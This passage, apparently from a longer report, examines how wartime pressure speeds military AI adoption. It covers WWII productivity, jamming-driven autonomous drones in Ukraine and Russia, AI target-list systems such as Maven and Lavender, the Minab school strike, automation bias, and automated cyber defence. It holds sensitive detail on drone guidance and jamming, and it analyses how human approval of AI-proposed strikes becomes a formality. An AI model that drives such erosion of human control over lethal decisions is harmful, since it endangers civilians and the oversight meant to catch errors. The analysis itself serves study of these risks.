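Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. In Field's example, an industry that makes only heavy bombers builds B-24s more and more cheaply, then stops, retools, and starts on B-29s, which cost about three times as much each. Costs fall on both production lines, so productivity seems to be rising almost all the time. Whether it rose over the whole period depends on whether a B-29 was worth three B-24s, and no market existed to settle that. Wartime statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat. The economist Robert Gordon remains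 unconvinced by Field's conclusion, but Field replies that any gains would have had little effect after 1945, because factories had learned to make goods that the country soon stopped buying.

Gross and Sampat give the best evidence that some of the war's effect on innovation lasted. They compare clusters, each a single technology in a single U.S. county, by the share of their 1940s patents that came from research funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Heavily and lightly funded clusters had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those with no funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the radar work, electronics patenting rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back briefly, and by 1960 was ten times its prewar level. The growth came from new firms that moved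 in or started up nearby rather than from the original contractors. Later federal money helped but was not necessary.

Some of this could be research that would otherwise have happened in another county. Gross and Sampat respond that American patenting rose relative to foreign patenting in the technologies the OSRD had funded, although several of the foreign competitors were rebuilding bombed industries. Their disagreement with Field is narrow. They think wartime research may help explain the long postwar boom, while he thinks most of its foundations were in place by 1941. Patents measure invention, not output, so a research program could redirect a country's technology for decades even if the country's factories gained little from the war.

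### Where AI differs

Between January 1942 and peak production, hours worked and floor space in aircraft plants each grew about two and a half times, while the number of planes produced grew three and a half times. In logarithmic terms, more labor and space therefore account for about 70 percent of the growth in output. Nearly four years passed between Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes and peak production, and most of that time went into building and staffing plants. Copying software takes no extra labor or floor space, so an AI tool that works for one command can reach the next as soon as somebody approves it. Running many copies does take chips, electricity and secure data centers, and the Pentagon's accreditation delays show that those still arrive slowly. But a country that already has the computing capacity could expand its use of AI in weeks, and would have correspondingly less time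 to notice a problem.

The need for workers also gave them leverage. Managers who could not replace absent riveters had to improve conditions to keep them, and Ilzetzki finds that absenteeism and quitting rose less in the plants that worked their people hardest. This leverage is the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and the war strengthened it. An organization that meets a surge in demand with AI has less reason to improve conditions for its workers.

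Supervision grew along with output. Aircraft makers filed detailed monthly reports, which the Air Forces frequently audited because the government was paying the costs. Every unit in the United States that flew Army planes reported its inventory daily by teletype, and clerks tracked more than 600,000 kinds of supplies on punch cards. This supervision didn't guarantee that weapons worked, as submarine crews found with the Navy's faulty Mark 14 torpedo, but it meant that thousands of people knew what the system was producing and could see when a delivery failed to arrive. AI can now compile such reports, and an agency short of staff will be tempted to let it check them too. That may eliminate the jobs of the people who would have caught its mistakes.

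Learning by necessity is a more worrying precedent when the new method is hard to inspect. If the pattern holds, the offices under the heaviest load will change their methods most, while having the least spare capacity to check them. A bad method in an aircraft plant soon led to missed deliveries or planes that failed inspection, but a flawed intelligence summary looks much like a good one.

Field's reason for thinking that wartime learning faded is also weaker for AI. Skill at building B-24s was of little use once demand for them ended, but a language model that drafts orders for an air staff can draft letters for a tax office with little change. The habits and contracts that an army forms in wartime could therefore spread through the rest of the government. Field's account of wartime disruption may apply better to AI. A sudden change of methods disrupted production for years even in an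 industry whose total output was rising rapidly, and a ministry that rushes AI into every office could likewise process far more work while doing much of it badly.

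## How jamming pushed Ukraine and Russia toward autonomous drones

American staffs adopted Maven largely because it saved time, but engineers in Ukraine and Russia put AI on their drones because the radio link between pilot and drone kept failing shortly before the drone reached its target. They first had software fly that last stretch, then other parts of the flight. Within four years of the 2022 invasion, Russia was apparently launching drones that could find and attack targets with no link to a person.

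### Why the link fails

Ukraine's most common strike weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers into its target using video from its camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and drone makers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Large stations disrupt wide areas, while portable sets with a range of 200 to 300 meters protect a tank or command post, cutting the link just as the pilot needs to aim.

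Besides enemy jamming, hills and buildings block the signal when a drone flies low, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. The signal is also delayed by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 64 kilometers an hour covers 36 to 53 meters in that time, so the pilot may be aiming at a place the truck has left. Operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeeded only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reached 30 to 50 percent. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024. He was excited by the technology when he joined and left "a bit disillusioned".

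Some engineers tried to preserve the link between pilot and drone rather than automate the drone. Skydio, an American company, had sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated them. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times before they had a model that could resist jamming. Other makers control the drone through a long fiber-optic cable, which resists jamming but reduces range and payload. Both methods keep a pilot in control until impact, so autonomy was not the only way to deal with jamming.

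Onboard software is light and cheap, however. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100. Bondar's interviewees agreed that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent, so that one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. They use or sell these systems, and the figures do not come from a published trial. But armies have reason to buy the modules even if the claim is badly exaggerated. Suppose a drone costs *c* and the module costs *m*, and the module raises the hit rate from *p* to *q*. Each hit then costs less with the module if

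*q* / *p* > 1 + *m* / *c*

Adding a $100 module to a $300 drone means the hit rate has to rise by only a third, for example from 15 to 20 percent, to keep the cost per hit the same.

### From the last 500 meters to the whole flight

Some kits give software a small role before the attack begins. The Ukrainian VGI-9, for example, has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The pilot takes over again on the other side.

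The bigger step is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target. A Fourth Law test team demonstrated it outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot flew a drone toward a car that an employee was driving, selected the car on his screen, and let go of the control stick after a red flash confirmed the lock. Software can take over for the last 500 meters, which is outside the range of a portable jammer, so the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot by the time the jammer cuts it.

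The pilot's decision to attack now has to cover the time the drone flies on its own. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to fly 500 meters. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the targeted car. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, makes a module that locks onto a target from a kilometer away and can operate on its own for up to three kilometers, which would take nearly two minutes at the same speed.

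Russia has a cruder version on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages. According to Bondar in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank or a van. All the mass-produced versions have some basic AI of this kind. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, against roughly 400 of its far more expensive Lancet attack drones.

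The next function to move on board was automatic target recognition, in which software detects, classifies and tracks objects. Ukrainian developers extended its range from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and two kilometers in good conditions. ZIR's version can recognize infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Correctly recognizing a minivan does not establish that it is a lawful target, so the pilot who confirms the attack must still judge whether it is.

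American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating without satellites in the 1980s by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The unit that does this on a Russian cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, while a modern one runs on a computer the size of a credit card, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons. Russia puts the small version, called Susanin, on the Molniya and on newer models of the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed drone. Susanin's images come from Google's maps, according to Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026). The method is less reliable in bad weather or poor visibility, or when the terrain has changed.

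People still choose the target when a drone uses image navigation, because a planner enters the destination. They lose that control when designers combine image navigation with target recognition and remove the person who confirms the attack.

### Drones with no link

The best-documented case is Russia's V2U, a small attack drone. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that an operator could use to reach them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they did have an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to AI. V2Us reportedly run a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition program. In her CSIS study of Russia, Bondar concludes from this evidence and the drones' behavior that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

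Without a modem, nobody could stop these drones after launch, but they could have been flying to coordinates set in advance rather than using software to pick targets. Bondar's most striking evidence that software picked the targets is a reported incident from May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. V2Us probably still had modems then, so an operator could have ordered the change, which makes the incident weaker evidence than it first appears. Given their recognition software, the later drones still more likely selected their own targets than flew to preset coordinates.

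In July 2026 Ukrainians found another Russian drone that apparently had no link to an operator. The following month, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) described wreckage with the same kind of Nvidia computer and unencrypted recognition software. The two reports may be about the same drone.

Attacks of this kind may have been possible earlier. In June 2026 a drone maker said that ten drones had attacked without human control in a 2024 test, though the claim is unverified. Bondar still found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield in March 2025, which would be consistent with a single trial that did not lead to regular use.

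By late 2026 jamming had much the same effect over a whole city. Kyiv has one system that blocks satellite navigation and another that blocks radio control. On December 2 the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that Russia was therefore hitting the capital "at random" with autonomously guided drones, according to UNN's *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system* (2026). He said that some jammed drones search for a target until their fuel runs out, while others may strike without precisely identifying one, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026).

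Kyiv's mayor reported 13 civilians killed over two days. Russian officials blamed Ukrainian jamming for the hits on civilian buildings. Beskrestnov rejects this in Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine*, arguing that jamming cannot disable the internal altimeter that sets the drone's height. His argument does not explain where a drone comes down after it loses its way, and he has a stake in defending Ukraine's jamming. But Russia chose to launch drones over a city when it could not guide them all the way to their targets.

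Rob Lee, of the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks some Russian drones are fully autonomous and others mix remote and automatic control. In OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, he warns that the recognition software produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without a person involved.

### How many drones use AI guidance

Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024. Bondar could confirm AI guidance on only 10,000 of them, about 0.5 percent, but cautioned that the real number might be much higher. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, she estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Ukraine had not published a target, so she was inferring its aims.

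Meeting such a goal would have meant moving from 0.5 to 50 percent in a year. That takes a logistic growth rate of about 5.3, or 24 times the 0.22 assumed earlier for slow peacetime adoption. Breaking Defense calculated that meeting the goal would also multiply the drones' killing power twelvefold, but Bondar's hit rates imply only a threefold increase. Two million drones that hit 15 percent of the time make 300,000 hits. If half of them hit 75 percent of the time instead, the total is 900,000.

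Neither government appears to have published a more recent share. Axe dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys. Yet Hunder described drones as "still mostly flown by pilots" in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (June 2026). Both accounts can be right, since a pilot flies a drone with terminal guidance until the last few hundred meters.

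Ukraine's defense ministry counted over 70 AI systems in use and over 200 companies in August 2026, but these figures don't show how many drones use AI. Former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones make 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. His figure covers all drones, with or without AI. In 24 Канал's *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів*, the aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap says that all Ukrainian long-range drones now have AI. He infers this partly from the difficulty of keeping a link open over Russia, where the Starlink satellite service does not work.

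The dates of adoption are better established than the shares. In early 2024 AI guidance did not yet work on small, cheap drones, and Russia had apparently tried it on the Lancet and dropped it. By mid-2026 it was in wide use, so adoption took about two and a half years. The handover of control may take longer, because experienced pilots can still fly by hand. But Bondar found that soldiers learn the assisted modes in a day or less, whereas manual flying takes long practice, so the number of pilots who can fly without the software may not keep up with the number who rely on it.

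### Combat footage as training material

The software improves quickly because the war supplies pictures of what it must recognize. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defense ministry's Avengers team, trained models on footage from cameras along major roads so they could spot Russian vehicles. When the Russians withdrew from the north, those cameras became much less useful, and the team turned to drone footage. Volunteers and companies labeled it to a common standard, which produced one large military dataset. The team tests models on separate images, for example of a tank in another color, under camouflage or behind an anti-drone net.

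Drone makers vetted by the ministry can select footage that matches their cameras and flying heights. They train their models inside a secure government system and take away only the finished, encrypted software. Many of these models are small and specialized, and developers can retrain them as conditions on a sector of the front change. Ukraine also shares data with allied countries through the Brave1 Dataroom project, so the war is improving software that other armies will use.

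Each countermeasure creates a need for more data. Jammers disrupt a drone's link to its operator, while decoys such as inflatable tanks are meant to fool its recognition software, so developers have to retrain the software on the new fakes. Updates can be fast. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and its engineers then update every station remotely.

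Combat therefore helps armies notice some failures sooner. An army soon learns that a model keeps missing tanks, but it may be slower to learn that a drone hit the wrong van. A drone that has lost its link sends back no video of its final approach, when the software is acting alone. Another drone may film the result, but that footage may not show who was inside the vehicle.

### The survival argument and the operators who remain

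Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia uses AI to make decisions in an attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defense, "we've lost". He argued that machines can decide in microseconds while people take minutes, hours or days, and that a defeated Ukraine would have no chance to debate the ethics of AI.

Ukrainian commanders also point out that Russia has far more soldiers. Bondar found that they broadly agree machines should replace people in direct combat. Ukraine carried out its first attack without infantry in December 2024, when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. People steered all the machines remotely, so the shortage of soldiers is a better explanation for Ukraine's interest in unmanned weapons than for letting software choose targets.

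Azhnyuk sells autonomous drones, but his argument is strong for air defense, where seconds matter and the target is usually a machine. Ukrainian automated turrets have already shot down jet-powered Gerans, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. His argument is weaker for an attack on a van far behind the front, where a person often has time to look at the target first. Azhnyuk would also postpone the ethical debate until after victory, when the army may already depend on the weapons.

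Ukraine's stated rule is that AI may not make the final decision to attack people. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the rule rests more on policy than on law. Several experts expect human operators to remain. Lee's reason is the errors AI makes, while UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) cites technology that cannot yet fully replace the operator. That limit may not last, since Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace humans.

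Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that full autonomy needs no new hardware or software. They think cheap weapons in large numbers could make up for an error rate of 25 percent, at least for an attacker who accepts the civilian deaths. Russia also has a particular reason to remove the operator, because it would need something like Starlink or a long chain of radio relays to attack moving targets far behind the front under human control.

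Software now steers many Ukrainian drones in the final approach and does much of the navigation on long-range drones. It has also taken over most of the transcription and sorting of intercepted Russian conversations, work in which the founder of one company, Griselda, claims to have cut human labor by 99 percent. People still choose targets, approve attacks, plan long-range missions and do most of the analysis of live drone video. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has struck Russian oil refineries, told Bondar's team that he receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages. As of early 2025, he and his colleagues still flew the final approach mainly by hand, with the target more than 1,250 kilometers away.

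Russia still relies on people for much of the same work. Operators choose the Lancet's targets, and Ukrainian specialists who studied a strike credited to its software concluded that a person had probably flown the drone to the end. But on the V2U, and apparently on some Molniyas and Gerans, software chooses the target. People still decide where to send those drones and how many to launch, but they cannot change or cancel the attack after takeoff.

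## What human approval becomes when AI proposes the targets: Gaza and Iran

On Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, a person picks the target and software steers the final approach. In Gaza and the war on Iran, software instead helped Israeli and American staffs, respectively, draw up lists of targets, which officers then approved. Both militaries cite that approval as evidence that people are still in control. It is good evidence only if the officers know enough and have enough time to reject a target.

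### From data to strike

A decision-support system is software that analyzes data and proposes actions for a person to approve. Maven, the one outsiders know most about, starts by pulling data together. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command (CENTCOM), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

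A target can enter the system when a computer-vision model detects an object in satellite or drone video and marks it with a yellow box, and an analyst then checks the detection. Planners can also load a site that intelligence agencies already have on file, even if nobody has looked at it recently.

Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can then use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Maven, which has been combined with Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, also suggests which unit should strike, based on distance, time and fuel. Analysts, lawyers and commanders review the target, and someone orders the strike from the same screen. Afterward the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

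AI also helps estimate how many civilians a strike may harm, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* from RUSI, a British defense research institute. An officer weighing civilian deaths against military gain may therefore be using a number from the same platform that proposed the target.

Most public information about Claude's role comes from the press. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the attack on Iran although President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. These figures are the official's estimates, not published measurements.

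### Minutes per target

If *R* people each review targets for *h* hours a day, and the system proposes *P* targets a day, the staff time available for each target, in minutes, is

*t* = 60 × *R* × *h* / *P*

Ten reviewers working twelve-hour days can spend 144 minutes on each target if they receive 50 a day, but about seven minutes if they receive 1,000.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. An article in the defense magazine War on the Rocks divides the day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. The same calculation for the whole campaign, 13,000 targets in 38 days, gives a little over four minutes. Both figures assume that one person makes every decision, one after another, on the day of the strike. But several people can review targets at once, and planners had prepared the first day's list before the war began,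 so the 86-second figure doesn't show how long an officer actually spent reviewing a target.

Staffing is a better guide to how much time people have for each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 people and the new one about 20. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets a day, with everyone working one twelve-hour shift, the old cell would have had more than 24 hours of staff time per target and the new one about 14 minutes.

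If Cukor is right that only 3 percent of the old time went on analysis, the loss of scrutiny is much smaller than the hundredfold it appears to be. The 24 hours contained about 43 minutes of analysis, and the new cell could give each target a third of that if it did nothing but analyze. This is a rough estimate that depends on Cukor's offhand percentage, but it helps explain why Maven's users feel they have gained time while critics, who could be describing the same change, see a collapse in review.

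### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems became public through anonymous accounts, mostly in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Arab News also names Fire Factory, one of several tools said to automate strike planning. It reports that analysts' output rose from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

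At face value that is a 730-fold increase. The comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, describing the fighting of May 2021. He was counting proposed targets, and he said the military attacked about half of them. He was also comparing ordinary years with a war, when any army looks harder for targets, so software can't account for the whole rise.

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, quote two users of Lavender. One recalled that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were waiting. The other said he spent 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

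Hill and Gerras treat this as a case of overload, but the numbers don't fit that explanation very well. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, an officer could give each target eight minutes. Unless he had many other duties, his superiors must have thought a longer look unnecessary. The sources who spoke to +972 said the army allowed the quick check after a sample showed Lavender to be right about 90 percent of the time, and that the officer mainly confirmed that the target was a man. If so, commanders had accepted an error rate in advance, and the approving officer had little left to decide.

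The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records. The denial and the officers' accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent examination while a particular unit skips it. The accounts come from a few anonymous officers, who can describe what they did but can't establish how common it was.

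### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave some of them advice labeled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make a targeting staff more prone to automation bias before it makes them less so.

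The participants were members of the public, and professionals might do better. Studies of doctors suggest that they do somewhat better, though they are far from immune to wrong AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology specialists estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors worse.

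In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a chatbot's advice on six cases. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases, and they scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the rest. All the doctors had a little over an hour for the six cases, far more time than reviewers had in any account of Lavender.

So a skilled reviewer who has time catches some of the machine's mistakes and adopts others. Nobody can assume the same percentages apply in an operations center, where reviewers are under orders and seldom learn whether a strike was a mistake. Hill and Gerras expect the pressure there to produce other shortcuts. Officers may approve targets in bundles, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Hill and Gerras also cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in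 which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thought and emotion when told that an algorithm had selected them. If this carries over to targets, software could make strikes psychologically easier to approve, as well as quicker.

These experiments mostly test how people respond to bad advice. Psychologists also study the opposite error, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't warn them. What American officials describe at Minab is closer to this error.

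### The school at Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Drop Site News's count of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and that another UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. Breaking Defense reports at least 175 dead.

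The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The fullest account of why the error went uncorrected is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. A wall separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and painted walls. In 2019 an analyst logged changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

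Planners loaded the site into Maven under its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalize targets. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth had sharply reduced, reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never required.

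Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are true, the staff had handed the software a check that it was not performing. No commander ordered that handover and no contract described it, so nobody had a reason to ask whether the software was doing the check.

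The officials are anonymous and may prefer to blame a machine for their colleagues' failures. Palantir also has reasons to deny fault. Klare reports that in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. RUSI calls it a human error made worse by cuts to civilian-harm work. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, believes that a person made the final decision. None of this conflicts with the later account. An old record caused the mistake, people approved the target, and the software moved it along faster than anyone was likely to check it again. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that nothing published shows AI choosing the school on its own.

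How much the software mattered is still uncertain. In October 2026 officials planned to hold back the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026).

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". As far as the evidence shows, humans did make the final decision at Minab. But the UN mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence.

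### Whether people and machines catch each other's mistakes

The Pentagon argues for combining humans and machines because each makes different errors. Stanley, its AI chief, told a conference that both make mistakes when working alone. He wants software to process the data quickly and a person to supply context and legal judgment, which he thinks would "drastically reduce the errors".

A little algebra shows when he would be right. Let *m* be the share of wrongly chosen targets that the software fails to flag, *h* the share that an attentive reviewer would miss, and *d* the share that the reviewer approves without really looking. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of wrong targets that gets through both is

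*m* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *h*]

Suppose the software and an attentive reviewer would each miss one wrong target in ten. If the reviewer checks every target, 1 percent of the wrong ones get through. If the reviewer approves four in five without looking, 8.2 percent do, barely fewer than the 10 percent the software would miss alone. How much the reviewer helps therefore depends on *d*, the share of targets approved without a check, and wartime tempo raises it.

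The formula also makes the Pentagon look better than it should, because human and software mistakes are often related. At Minab, the planners and the software relied on the same wrong record. Even a more attentive officer would have needed something from outside the system, such as a recent photograph, to catch the error.

Some evidence supports Stanley. After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, and the military has tightened its procedures for updating old targets. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. Software can look for a playground at every site on a list of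 a thousand, which twenty tired people cannot do. But Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, and the more checking it does, the less reason reviewers have to check targets themselves.

The War on the Rocks article proposes going further in this direction, with AI that raises legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation while the officer is deciding. It also separates two questions that British targeting doctrine gives to different advisers. A lawyer considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the military should carry it out. A lawful strike on a commander might wreck secret peace talks, and no database holds a rule for weighing that risk. Software could leave the officer more time for the second question, but commanders may use the time to approve more strikes instead, as the Iran campaign suggests.

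### What approval was worth before AI

Slow human review has failed in the same way. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the target.

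People also deferred to machines before language models existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software in American Patriot batteries misclassified friendly aircraft as threats, and crews who could have stopped the launches did not. The batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

So outdated records and unquestioned recommendations existed before AI, but AI increases the number of targets exposed to them. If one site in a hundred has an out-of-date label, there will be one such site for every two lists of 50, on average, and about ten in a list of 1,000. Reviewers who are no more careless than their predecessors will then kill more people by mistake, unless their attention grows with the list. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, makes a similar point to Angelo when he says that AI multiplies the degree of error.

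The software also shapes the choice, because a reviewer can reject a proposed target but seldom sees the ones ranked too low to show. The War on the Rocks article calls this a "triage trap". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI won't change who is responsible for mistakes but will obscure people's sense of responsibility, which could make them more willing to use force.

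Formal approval can probably continue long after real control is lost, because signing takes seconds and provides the responsible person the law of war requires. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House warns in Klare's article that human approval could become "a mere formality". A high rejection rate would be some evidence that humans still have real control, but neither military appears to publish its rate. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

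Still, human control weakened in these cases only over individual targets. Commanders kept the power to decide how many strikes to launch and how much error to accept, and after Minab they changed the software. An army would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account of a state that people no longer steer only if those decisions also passed to AI.

Hill and Gerras argue that weapons that kill without human approval are probably inevitable, because in a fast war people who insist on approving each strike will either hold up the whole system or only pretend to decide. They add that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer. Their argument about speed is strongest when the enemy sets the pace, as with incoming missiles. It explains little about Minab, where the target was a fixed building and the United States had chosen the day of the attack.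 Taking another day to check recent photographs would have delayed the opening strike and put surprise at some risk, but no opponent acting at machine speed prevented it.

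## Why constant cyberattack favours automated network defence

Unlike the planners of the Minab strike, network defenders sometimes face an enemy who forces them to decide in seconds. An intruder who breaks into one machine may reach another before an analyst has read the first warning, so software that can immediately cut off the compromised machine is appealing. Demand for it does not depend on war, because states break into each other's networks all the time.

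### A conflict with no end date

Gray-zone conflict means hostile acts between states, such as cyber intrusion and sabotage, that stay below the level of open war. It has no formal start or end. In a May 2026 lecture, Anne Keast-Butler, director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described Russia as waging hybrid war daily, according to TechRadar's *GCHQ debuts world first AI cyber defense system to detect threats*.

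American doctrine also assumes that rival states are in constant contact in cyberspace. Under "persistent engagement", which the US military adopted in 2018, American operators contest rivals every day instead of waiting to retaliate for a major attack. The companion idea, "defend forward", means disrupting hostile activity as close as possible to its source. Erica Lonergan notes in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* that the first Trump administration introduced both ideas and the Biden administration kept them. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House (2026) promises to defeat adversaries before they breach American networks. It also adds AI to the doctrine, pledging to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defense and disruption, as quoted by SecurityWeek. Agentic AI plans and carries out actions on its own.

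Weak but constant pressure can eventually bring adoption forward as far as an intense war does. On the logistic curve used earlier, a permanent conflict that raises the rate of adoption by only 20 percent takes a little over a year to bring later adoption forward as far as a 38-day campaign at triple speed does. After 30 years, it has brought adoption forward by six years, as much as a three-year war at triple speed. Nobody has measured the true size of the effect.

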